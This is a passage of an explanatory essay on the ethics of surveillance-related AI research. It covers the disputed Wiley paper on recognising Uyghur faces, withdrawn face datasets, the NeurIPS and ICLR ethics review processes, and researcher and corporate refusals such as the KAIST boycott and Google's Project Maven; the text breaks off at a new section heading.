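"Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition" appeared in August 2018 in *WIREs Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, a Wiley journal. Four of its authors worked in China, and the fifth, Wanquan Liu, was a computer scientist at Curtin University in Perth, Australia. The team had more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students aged 18 to 22 at Dalian Minzu University in north-eastern China, 100 from each of three ethnic groups. They tested which parts of the face best distinguished the groups. A T-shaped region that included the eyes, nose and mouth did best, with an accuracy of 78%, compared with 33% for guessing.

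That result is impressive for a laboratory exercise but poor for a police camera. In a crowd of 10,000 that included 100 Uyghurs, software that flagged 78% of the Uyghurs and 22% of everyone else would send 78 correct alerts and 2,178 false ones. The study also had no photographs of Han Chinese, who make up most of the people Chinese police cameras record. Coda Story found no evidence that police or surveillance companies had applied the paper's results.

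The authors suggested that their work might help anthropologists. They also wrote that face recognition had "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security", as Needham reported for Reuters. Chinese government foundations funded the study.

Few people noticed the paper until May 2019, when a doctoral student, Os Keyes, posted its abstract on Twitter. The journal's editor-in-chief, Witold Pedrycz, responded that facial recognition could have good and bad consequences and that the editors did not support malicious uses. In September four researchers asked Wiley to retract the paper. Wiley declined, saying that the article was about "a specific technology and not an application of that technology", according to the Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science*.

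Wiley also argued that developers had designed facial recognition around white faces and that the field "is enriched by expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects". That would be a good defence of a study that improved the recognition of individual Uyghurs, but IPVM pointed out that this paper was about recognising ethnicity, and the researchers had found that their T-shaped regions were unsuitable for general face recognition.

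### Curtin's finding and the paper's status

Yves Moreau, who led the campaign against the forensic genetics papers, had also been pressing Wiley since 2019. In August 2021 Curtin University wrote to him with the findings of its own investigation. Liu had breached the Australian research code by failing to provide evidence of ethics approval or the students' informed consent, Curtin found, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese facial recognition scholar 'ignored questions, went home'* (2021). Curtin also objected to Liu being named as a co-author when he had helped only with technical matters. It had asked Wiley "multiple times" to retract the paper.

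IPVM obtained two documents that the authors had sent to Wiley. One was an undated, unsigned consent form that described the research as non-commercial but did not tell the students that it was about identifying their ethnic groups. The other was an approval letter from Dalian Minzu University, dated two months after they had submitted the paper.

Liu refused to answer some of Curtin's questions and fell ill during the investigation. In May 2021 he resigned and joined Sun Yat-sen University, one of China's leading universities. Curtin therefore had few ways left to penalize him by the time it reported its findings.

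Wiley had already issued an *Expression of Concern* about a different problem in September 2020. The authors said they had collected the data in 2014, but did not explain why images from the same collection seemed to appear in a 2010 article. In January 2022 the journal removed Liu's affiliation with Curtin. Its note, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), states that the authors had ethics and consent approval from Dalian Minzu University. Wiley could therefore cite an approval, but Curtin did not accept it.

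In March 2024 the journal added a third suspicious source, a 2012 master's thesis, to its warning. The *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024) still covers only the dates and a reused figure, and it is unclear whether Wiley has taken further action since.

In a similar case, *IEEE Access* did retract a separate study based on the same faces, because its authors had deleted the database or let it disappear and did not reply when asked about consent. Wiley's warning would be reasonable if the authors in its case were still looking for their records, but after several years without an explanation, the journal seems to have had little reason to keep waiting.

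### Opinion among researchers in 2020

The Wiley paper was one of several such cases. In 2017 researchers at Xinjiang University described a face database of at least 800 Uyghur and Kazakh "volunteers" in a paper published by the IEEE, an American engineering association. In August 2018 China's largest biometrics conference met in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, with prominent American researchers as keynote speakers. One paper there, from the Ministry of Public Security, dealt with attempts to trick police iris scanners. Springer Nature published the proceedings, and a spokesperson told Coda Story that the conference allowed open discussion of "all research".

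By 2020 many researchers were uneasy about this kind of work. That year *Nature* surveyed 480 people working in facial recognition, computer vision and AI. Biometric Update reported in *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say* that 71% said biometric research on vulnerable populations was or might be unethical, while roughly a quarter found it acceptable with consent.

Far fewer respondents supported a ban, with only around 15% saying that nobody should study sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity from faces. More than 40% wanted researchers to obtain informed consent, and a slight majority favoured ethical peer review to prevent abuses. More than 40% supported greater diligence and retractions by journals, while fewer supported refusing to fund or work with the organisations involved.

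The respondents also worried more about private companies using facial recognition than about government agencies, and more about government agencies than about police. Even so, over 40% wanted a ban on real-time mass surveillance with the technology.

Two-thirds of the respondents came from Europe and North America, so the survey is weak evidence about the Chinese laboratories that produced most of the disputed papers. People with strong views on ethics may also have been more likely to reply. But the answers suggest that journals found it easier to ask for consent forms than to rule out a topic because consent forms had far more support among the people who write and review the papers. Anil Jain, a leading biometrics researcher who had been on the advisory board of the Urumqi conference, warned against letting bad actions "curtail scientific exchange".

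### Withdrawing a dataset

A retracted paper usually stays online with a notice, but researchers who withdraw a dataset usually just take it off their website.

Two datasets withdrawn in 2019, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, became the standard examples. Microsoft researchers had released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016, with about 10 million images of about 100,000 people. It was supposed to contain celebrities, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains that many were people who simply had to maintain a presence online. DukeMTMC, also from 2016, came from video cameras on the campus of Duke University in North Carolina. Researchers used it to test software that follows many people from one camera to the next, and its creators mentioned "sports, security, or surveillance" as possible applications.

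Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, investigated how these datasets were made and who used them. Users of Microsoft's images included IBM, Nvidia and the Chinese facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, according to a newspaper investigation carried by BusinessDay. The people in the pictures had not given consent.

The creators removed both datasets in 2019, in April according to *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) or in June according to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020). Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university ethics board's guidelines by recording outdoors and releasing the data without protections. Neither team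 told other researchers to stop using the images. The creators of Tiny Images, another withdrawn collection, did better by asking people to stop using it and delete their copies.

By then there were many copies. Other researchers had removed errors from the images, cropped them or added labels, and then released the results as new datasets. They had also published pre-trained models, which are programs already trained on the images. Someone who downloads one can build a face recognition system without the photographs. The original licence for MS-Celeb-1M, which disappeared along with the website, allowed only non-commercial research. Peng and colleagues found 21 online repositories with models trained on the dataset, and only three kept this restriction.

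### Use after withdrawal

Peng and colleagues measured how much researchers still used the data. For each dataset, they compiled about 1,400 papers that cited it or its best-known offshoots, then read a 20% sample and recorded which images or models each paper had used. The table shows the uses in papers published in 2020.

| | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample, all years | 275 | 276 |
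| Uses in 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| of the original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| of a derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| of a pre-trained model | 0 | 26 |

Multiplying by five gives roughly 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M in the full collections, and the true numbers are probably higher because the collections were incomplete. Some of these researchers may have started work before the withdrawal or never heard about it. The study also cannot show how many more papers there would have been if the creators had left the data online. It does show that removing the original files could hardly have stopped the research, since most users were getting the data elsewhere.

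A later, lower count doesn't establish that use of MS-Celeb-1M fell. In *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023) found only four systems on the code-sharing site GitHub that used the dataset in December 2022, and they compared this with the 21 repositories in the earlier study by Peng and colleagues. But they had searched Google for the dataset's name, while Peng and colleagues had traced particular models.

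DukeMTMC remained a standard test for person re-identification, the task of recognising the same person on different cameras. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) names it as one of the two datasets that the reviewed studies used most. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the creators of the Duke datasets abandoned them over privacy concerns, but still reports results on three of these datasets.

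Some of the reuse serves privacy research. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection built partly from MS1MV2, a cleaned-up version of MS-Celeb-1M, to test methods that disguise faces in photographs. This may be a worthwhile use, but the people in the Microsoft images have still not agreed to it.

Researchers also keep citing retracted papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that 212 of 397 retracted papers, or 53%, had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of these citations may be critical, so they are weaker evidence of continued use than a team training software on withdrawn photographs. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024), datasets still had no standard withdrawal procedure, and creators often withdrew them without explanation.

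### The paper on criminal faces

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced that two professors and a graduate student had developed software to predict whether someone was a criminal "based solely on a picture of their face". In its press release, the university claimed 80% accuracy and "no racial bias", and said the software was meant to help law enforcement prevent crime. It also said that Springer Nature would publish the paper in a book series.

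More than 1,000 researchers signed an open letter asking Springer Nature to withdraw the paper and to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, VentureBeat reported. They objected mainly to the data. No photograph shows whether someone is a criminal, so developers have to take that label from the police or the courts. If police arrest more people from one group, a classifier can learn to associate that group's faces with crime, and it will score well when tested against the same records.

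Springer Nature said it would not publish the paper, according to Machine Learning Times, and the university deleted its press release. The letter made the dispute public, but the news reports do not show that it caused the rejection.

Critics of the Harrisburg paper could argue that the software did not do what its developers claimed, which is an ordinary reason to reject a paper. Opponents of the Uyghur paper lacked that argument, because the Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students did belong to different groups and the classifier could often tell them apart. A reviewer who checked only the science might well recommend publishing such a paper, even though better accuracy would make the software more dangerous. The Harrisburg paper was also still unpublished, so the publisher could reject it without having to justify a retraction.

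### Method and application

Wiley's distinction between a technology and its application is old. The Prindle Institute's article traces it to early scientific societies, whose founders promised to leave moral questions alone in return for freedom of inquiry. In the twentieth century the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that society, not the discoverer, was responsible for how people used a discovery. The philosopher Heather Douglas disagrees. She thinks scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness, and that outsiders cannot take over this duty because they don't understand the work well enough.

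The article also uses consent to argue against Wiley's position. The students could not give informed consent without knowing what the research was for, so a publisher that insists on consent has already accepted that the purpose matters. This is a good argument, although it doesn't settle how much the researchers have to foresee about later uses. The consent form didn't tell the students that the software would sort faces by ethnic group, which the researchers could have disclosed without predicting what the police in Xinjiang would do with it.

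Peng and colleagues point out that American federal rules tell university ethics boards not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board can therefore validly approve a study without considering how police might use the results.

A paper's labels are often a good guide to its purpose. Software that labels a new face "Uyghur", "Tibetan" or "Korean" already sorts people into those groups, without an engineer having to adapt it. The distinction between method and application is weakest here. An editor who knows that police are buying the same function to track one of the groups has good reason to refuse the paper, even if every student in the dataset signed a proper consent form.

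Ethnic labels alone are not enough, however. Wei and colleagues sorted people by gender and estimated ethnicity so that their test collection would not consist mainly of one group. This reduced the largest ethnic category from 53 times the size of the smallest to 2.3 times. They wanted to measure privacy, and a rule against all ethnic labels would have stopped them from checking whether a method worked equally well for everyone.

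Their scoring system rates a disguise higher if software assigns the new face the same age, gender and ethnicity as the original. A method could therefore score well by hiding a Uyghur man's identity while leaving him just as likely to set off a Uyghur alarm.

The label test also doesn't show who will use a system. Abdulrahman and Mustafa, both at universities in the Kurdistan region of Iraq, worked on distinguishing Kurdish from Arab men by their faces in *Iraqi Kurd or Arab Male Authenticity Detection Based on Facial Feature* (2024). The function is as plain as in the Wiley paper, but an editor would need to know about local policing to judge the danger, and might not expect a threat from the researchers' own community.

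General computer vision research usually gives no grounds for retraction. A paper might describe a better way to train any image classifier and test it on animals and cars, with correct results, no missing consent and no ethnic labels. A company can then add ethnic labels itself. Chinese identity cards carry both a photograph and the holder's ethnic group, so the state has labelled examples without needing the 300 students from Dalian. Kalluri and colleagues found that even papers about "objects" can include people among their categories, but a "person" category doesn't show whether a carmaker or a police force will buy the technology.

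DukeMTMC lies between these cases. Its creators openly mentioned surveillance, but software that follows a person between cameras also has other uses, such as following a footballer. They had broken the ethics board's guidelines, which gave them a clear reason to withdraw the videos. If they had filmed consenting actors instead, they could have done the same tracking research, and police could have used the results just as easily.

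## Ethics review at AI conferences

Journals mostly dealt with the disputed papers on Uyghur faces and DNA years after publishing them. Large AI conferences try to catch ethical problems while a paper is still under review. Much of the field's best-known work appears at these conferences, so a rejection can matter a great deal to researchers. But conferences rarely reject papers on ethical grounds, and a 2026 study suggests that authors seldom change their research after a reviewer raises an ethical concern.

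### One paper's path through review

Suppose a team submits a paper on software that follows a pedestrian from one camera to the next to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, the team completes a checklist that covers research ethics and social impact as well as technical matters, but doesn't have to include a separate section on wider consequences. Reviewers are told that a "no" on the checklist is usually not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harm.

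Several researchers then review the paper. A reviewer who sees a serious ethical problem can raise an ethics flag by ticking a box on the review form. One of the eight specific options is "Human rights (including surveillance)". Area chairs, who each oversee a group of papers, can also flag a paper.

A flagged paper goes to specialist ethics reviewers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each ethics reviewer to review up to five papers, mainly during two weeks in July. They comment on a paper's risks and recommend ways to reduce them, and the authors can reply. The ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper, but the ordinary reviewers and the area chair consider their comments. In extreme cases, the program chairs, who run the review process, can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. In past cases, the conference gave the authors guidance and invited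 them to revise and resubmit.

Throughout this process, reviewers don't know who wrote the paper, and NeurIPS forbids them to find out. Authors leave out their acknowledgements at first and add a funding statement only after acceptance. Anonymity protects authors from favouritism and prejudice, but it also hides some of the best evidence of state involvement. In forensic genetics, critics looked for police officers among the authors and police colleges among the funders, but a NeurIPS ethics reviewer would see neither. Whether an institution may submit papers at all is a separate legal question, and NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* (2026) includes an apology from the organisers for a mistake about US sanctions.

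### What the code forbids

Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, as printed in the 2026 handbook, researchers should not use surveillance to predict "gender, race, sexuality, or other protected characteristics" or to endanger anyone's well-being. NeurIPS also strongly discourages "any work that could be used to deny people rights" such as privacy, liberty and freedom of religion.

Software that picks out Uyghur faces for the police clearly breaks the first rule. The pedestrian tracker is harder to judge. A government could use it to violate people's privacy, but the same is true of much computer vision research, and the code only discourages work with that risk. Its outright bans cover research that facilitates illegal activity and research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. A ban on illegal activity does little to constrain a government that writes its own surveillance laws. Under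 the code, researchers should also consult local laws before collecting bulk surveillance data, but this would not stop a police laboratory whose government permits the collection.

NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) gave reviewers more detailed advice. It says authors should replace a harmful application if it is incidental to their paper, and gives the extreme example of swapping ethnicity classification for bird classification. That would improve the paper, but anyone could still apply the method to faces. The guidelines also acknowledge that real-world effects often come from many papers together, which makes it difficult to blame any one of them, but reviewers have to decide on one paper at a time.

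The rule on withdrawn datasets is much easier to enforce, because an organiser can search every submission for a dataset's name in minutes. Authors should not use data that its creators have taken down, except to audit or criticise it. The 2023 guidelines give a version of DukeMTMC as an example.

### From impact statements to ethics reviews

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. A year later it made the statement optional and introduced the checklist. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found a discussion of social impact in only 33% of the 2021 papers. Of the 231 discussions studied closely, about 14% mentioned malicious users, such as people who might use the work for surveillance. Only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm they described,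 and 2% reported having put one into practice.

NeurIPS piloted ethics reviews in 2020 and expanded them in 2021. That year reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). The chairs accepted eight papers on condition of specific changes, and all eight were eventually accepted in full. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time. A separate track for datasets rejected another paper partly for ethical reasons.

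Whether a paper was flagged for ethics depended heavily on who reviewed it. In an experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. In about a quarter of the cases with two specialist ethics reviewers, the two disagreed on whether there was an ethical problem.

Reviewers also missed papers on surveillance. The organisers found some of these late in the process by searching for keywords, and found others that used withdrawn datasets, including the Duke videos and Microsoft's celebrity faces. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers had to search again the next year for papers on surveillance and facial recognition that nobody had flagged.

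NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023) describe it as the result of several years' work. *Research Ethics* adapts the code for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

### How many flags concern surveillance

Flags cover issues ranging from plagiarism to carbon emissions. In the early years, the category closest to state misuse was "inappropriate potential applications and impact", for which the organisers gave human rights concerns as an example. The table combines the 2021 figures with those NeurIPS (2023) published for 2022 and 2023, and covers only the main track.

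| Year | Papers submitted | Papers flagged | Flagged for inappropriate applications | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 52 | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 | 47 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 76 | 0.6% |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 are preliminary, and Luccioni and her co-chairs give a higher total of 419 flagged papers for 2022. The category is broader than state misuse, since it could include a tool for making fake videos, but a reviewer worried about surveillance might have chosen "privacy and security" instead. Even with every 2023 flag in that category added, the total would be at most 167 papers, or 1.4% of submissions.

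This is very few for a field with so many uses in surveillance. Kalluri and colleagues found that 90% of the computer vision papers they sampled extracted data about humans. Together, the two figures suggest that ethics reviewers see only a small part of the research that police might find useful. They are not directly comparable, because NeurIPS covers much more than computer vision and most papers that extract data about humans would not deserve a flag.

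NeurIPS reviewers can now flag papers under a separate category for human rights and surveillance, so the organisers could count these cases much more precisely.

### What ethics reviewers ask for

Liu and colleagues also read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from 2021. Two-thirds of the reviews recommended adding something, such as a discussion of possible misuse or more detail about the data. Only 6% recommended removing anything. In one case that raised surveillance concerns, the reviewer wanted the authors to add advice on how other researchers could work responsibly. In another case, the authors promised to expand their discussion of social impact to include surveillance. Neither change would make the software less useful to police.

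The sample probably leaves out the worst cases, because it includes all the accepted papers that had an ethics review but few of the rejected ones. Another 215 rejected papers had ethics reviews that their authors did not make public.

Other conferences have also preferred accepting papers with conditions to rejecting them. In 2023 the program chairs of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) reviewed 190 flagged papers and sent at least 20 to an ethics committee for detailed discussion. They accepted five on condition that the authors addressed the committee's concerns. ICLR reported that the remaining papers were accepted without further revision or rejected on technical merit.

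Conferences on language technology have been stricter at times. *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) keeps for future organisers, lists ten rejections on ethical grounds out of 262 flagged papers at ACL's 2025 conference. A related conference flagged 280 papers in 2021 and rejected none. The table doesn't give reasons for the ten rejections, so they may have had nothing to do with governments, but they show that organisers can reject papers on ethical grounds.

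### Tracing flagged papers to their next version

Rejection often doesn't end a project, because the authors can submit the paper to another conference a few months later. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., September 2026) examined what authors do with flagged papers after a rejection. The study used ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, while NeurIPS and ICML publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

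The team collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and 185,194 reviews. In total, 2,498 papers were flagged by at least one reviewer, with the yearly number rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for later versions, using the authors' surnames, title variants and important terms from the abstract. This produced 6,618 candidates, which they narrowed to 601 likely matches. They read each pair and kept the 446 they were confident were the same project.

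They then found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. A revision counted as a change in the research only if it affected the methods (such as data, models and experiments) or procedures (such as consent, oversight and data release) that the reviewer had objected to. If a reviewer had complained about privacy, for example, removing names from the data would count as a change in the research, but adding a paragraph about privacy would count only as a change in wording.

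| Change after the flag | Papers | Share of 446 |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors did not change the criticised part of the research. The other 76 papers (17%) included some substantial improvements. Some authors introduced consent or ethics board review, and others removed identifying details or restricted access to their data.

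To find out why authors made so few changes, the team read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. In at least one case, that reviewer scored the paper higher than the others did, so the authors had little reason to think that ethics had led to its rejection.

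The researchers also requested interviews about these 25 papers, and three authors agreed. One said that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers" and described revisions such as adding another table. The second cut a criticised part of the paper and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of labelling, but still described review as an "editorial process". The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results almost unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. Three volunteers cannot represent thousands of authors, but their accounts fit what the researchers saw in the papers.

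### How far to trust the 17%

The researchers found later versions of only 24% of the rejected or withdrawn papers, and they could not tell whether any of the others had been abandoned because of an ethics flag. They also left out the flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes to get them accepted.

Some of the flags were probably mistaken too. At NeurIPS in 2022, the organisers found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged papers. If the same share of the ICLR flags were mistaken, and nobody changed a paper in response to those, then about 23% of the justified flags would have led to a change, compared with 17% of all flags.

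Other weaknesses could make 17% an overestimate of the flags' effect. The study has no comparison group of rejected papers without flags, and authors may improve their methods between submissions for other reasons. The coding also required judgment, and although the four researchers met regularly to keep their labels consistent, they did not report how often they agreed. But the errors would have to be very large for the results to show that flags usually change research.

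### Why surveillance papers are a harder case

Nishi and colleagues do not report how many of the 2,498 flags concerned surveillance or harmful applications. They break down the concerns only for the 25 papers they read closely, four of which involved harmful applications. They chose these papers to cover different outcomes, so four out of 25 is not an estimate of the overall share. The 17% covers all ethical concerns, and the figure for surveillance could be quite different.

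The success rate is probably lower when the problem is the purpose of the research. The improvements listed in the study mostly concern how researchers collect, check and share data. Authors who forgot to get consent can fix that without giving up their project. But if the problem is that software tracks people through a city, there may be no acceptable version, and the authors would have to drop the work or change its purpose. If they dropped it, the study would not count this as a success because there would be no later version to find.

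The study is strong evidence about researchers' behaviour but not about governments'. Even if every flagged author changed course, police could use published methods that nobody had flagged, and their suppliers could develop new ones without submitting anything to a conference.

### Carrying flags over, earlier review and better matching

Nishi and colleagues mainly recommend requiring authors to tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags. Authors would confidentially state the type of concern and whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then look at the issue without showing the ordinary reviewers the earlier review or its scores.

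This would address a real weakness, since the next reviewers may well miss a problem that the first group found. It would also require a change of practice at NeurIPS, which currently tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper because this could reveal the authors' identities. A separate ethics reviewer would mostly avoid that problem. Conferences would also need a way to clear mistaken flags, or one careless reviewer could burden a project for years. Authors could still escape the rule by submitting to a conference or journal without it. The benefit for surveillance research would be modest because so few of these papers are flagged.

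Earlier review would have more effect on the research itself, because by the time a paper reaches a conference, the team has usually collected the data and finished most of the experiments. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences could require authors to submit their plans for ethics review before submitting a full paper. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) similarly argues for review at the start of a project, but by a board at the researchers' own institution.

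Research institutions seem better placed than conferences to review plans early. NeurIPS had 396 ethics reviewers in 2023 and more than 12,000 papers in its main track, so reviewing every plan would have meant about 31 per reviewer, compared with the limit of five in 2026. A university board can also see who is funding the project. But a police college's board is unlikely to object to police work, just as the Ministry of Justice's own committee approved forensic genetics research in China. Early review is therefore most useful for researchers who haven't thought about misuse and least useful for those working for the police.

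The third proposal is to match reviewers better to papers, because authors easily dismiss criticism from reviewers who don't seem to understand their field. Reviewers and organisers at NeurIPS were asking for this in 2022. For state misuse, the reviewer also needs to know how the police operate in the country concerned. A specialist in privacy law might consider a collection of student photographs harmless, while someone who had studied Xinjiang would recognise the ethnic groups and ask why the software needed to tell them apart. Better matching would be fairly easy to try, but ethics reviewers would still have no power to reject a paper.

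Conferences could also show ethics reviewers the funding statement while keeping the authors' names hidden. This would occasionally reveal who the authors were, but reviewers would learn about a police grant before the decision instead of after it.

### Research that protects people under surveillance

Conferences could encourage work that makes surveillance harder instead of trying to stop harmful research, as Barez and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, proposed in 2025. They want more research on protecting privacy, explaining automated decisions, and building tools that people can use against surveillance. They suggest that the big AI conferences reserve tracks for such work and that funders create grants for it.

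One of the privacy techniques is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation so that the result reveals very little about any one person. A procedure M meets this standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can raise the probability of any result by no more than about 10.5%. Barez and colleagues hope that techniques like this will make mass data collection less useful to governments. However, the data holder has to add the noise, and a police force looking for particular people has no reason to. The researchers concede that differential privacy cannot stop a government from making people accept cameras.

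Better explanations of a system's decisions could help people challenge them. One goal is a certificate showing that a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, affects the system's score by no more than a set amount. A court could use such a certificate to check a system that detects welfare fraud, but it would be little help in a country where courts don't question the security services.

The third kind of research doesn't depend on the government's cooperation. It includes software that subtly alters a face in a photograph so that facial recognition fails, and methods for disguising patterns in internet traffic. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that these tools can stop working when the surveillance software is updated, that platforms may ban them, and that disadvantaged people may benefit least.

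There is little evidence yet that the proposal would work. Barez and colleagues counted accepted papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR that contained certain keywords, to show how much attention the field pays to protective research. But the keywords include "interpretable", "attention head" and "federated learning", which many researchers use for reasons unrelated to government abuse. The count also covers only what researchers publish, not whether anyone under surveillance uses it.

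To answer the objection that governments will always win a technical arms race, the researchers point to PGP, which encrypts email, and Tor, which hides who is visiting a website. They argue that such cheap tools can shift power towards citizens. The examples are encouraging, but the researchers give no measurements of how far either tool limited surveillance. Both tools also protect communications, which can be encrypted in a way that a face passing a camera can't. Better evidence would come from testing face disguises against the systems police actually use, and repeating the tests after each update.

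Some critics also worry that safeguards make it easier to accept systems that governments should ban. Barez and colleagues agree that some uses may deserve a ban, but argue that people need protection until a ban is in place, and afterwards if the authorities ignore it. This is a good reason to support research on safeguards alongside ethics review. It is also practical for conferences, because reviewers can reward a useful privacy tool without agreeing on which governments are abusive or guessing how the police will use someone else's paper.

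## Refusing partners and contracts: universities, researchers and companies

Researchers, universities and companies can refuse to work on a project or for a particular customer. In 2018 such refusals quickly won concessions from a South Korean university and Google. But another company took over Google's military work, and Google later dropped its restrictions. In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal business.

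### Naming a partner, a project or a use

In a targeted refusal, researchers, universities or companies withhold labour, money or access from a specific partner, project or use. Excluding a country affects all its scientists, whatever they work on. A university refused over one laboratory can end the refusal by closing it, but a scientist from an excluded country usually can't change the policy that led to the exclusion.

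| Case | Who refused | What they wanted | What they got | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 2018 | More than 50 foreign researchers | No autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | A promise from the university's president | The defence AI centre went ahead |
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees | Google's exit from a drone project | No renewal of the contract | Palantir took over, and Google accepted classified military work in 2026 |
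| iFlytek, 2020 | The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | An end to its own partnership | The partnership ended | iFlytek continued to grow without MIT |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft, after a staff campaign | No mass surveillance of civilians on its cloud | Microsoft disabled some services | The unit reportedly planned to use another cloud |

Two of these cases concern military technology, which governments can use lawfully, so they are better evidence of how refusals work than of how to stop repression.

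### The KAIST boycott

In 2018 KAIST, one of South Korea's leading science universities, opened a centre for defence AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Korean media reported that the centre was working on armed quadcopters and AI-equipped submarines. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, organised an open letter signed by more than 50 researchers. They said they would boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control", according to Fortune (2018).

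KAIST had good reason to respond because it could not easily replace its contacts with leading foreign laboratories, and the letter stated exactly what would end the boycott. The university denied any intention of building such weapons, and its president gave the assurance the letter asked for. The signatories called off the boycott within days, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*.

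The promise may have changed little at KAIST. NDTV reported that the centre still planned to work on command and control systems, navigation for large undersea drones, and object tracking and recognition. All of these could be useful in weapons. If KAIST had never intended to build autonomous weapons, the boycott produced a public commitment but no change in research. The letter didn't ask for inspections, and it is unclear how the centre has interpreted "meaningful human control" since then.

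Walsh hoped the boycott would also add urgency to the following week's United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018), which published the letter. A promise from one university could do little about autonomous weapons in general.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's employees had a different kind of leverage, because the company needed their labour. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When Google's part in it became public in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to end it, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). Google described its role as "nonoffensive". On 1 June it told staff that it would finish the 18-month contract in March 2019 and not renew it. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google did not promise to avoid other military AI contracts.

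At least a dozen people resigned from Google over the contract (AI News, 2019). Google's employees changed what the company did, but the Pentagon continued the project with Palantir, a data analysis company. Other technology giants had wanted the work when Google won it (The Intercept, 2019), so the Pentagon was unlikely to be without a supplier for long.

The protest had a longer effect on Google. The company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, and it became wary of defence work. It removed that pledge in February 2025. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The 2018 campaign therefore delayed Google's return to military work by several years, which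 is an achievement even though Maven continued.

Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the 2026 deal, and the number later rose to about 1,000. This time Google did not give way, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, thought layoffs had weakened technology workers. She also said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder to organise. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, said that some colleagues did not know about the deal.

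The employees' case was also weaker because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would put it at a disadvantage. The protesters had asked Google to give up one contract in 2018, but in 2026 they were asking it to reject terms that most of the industry had accepted, at a time when the government was punishing a company that had refused them.

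### iFlytek and an Israeli intelligence unit

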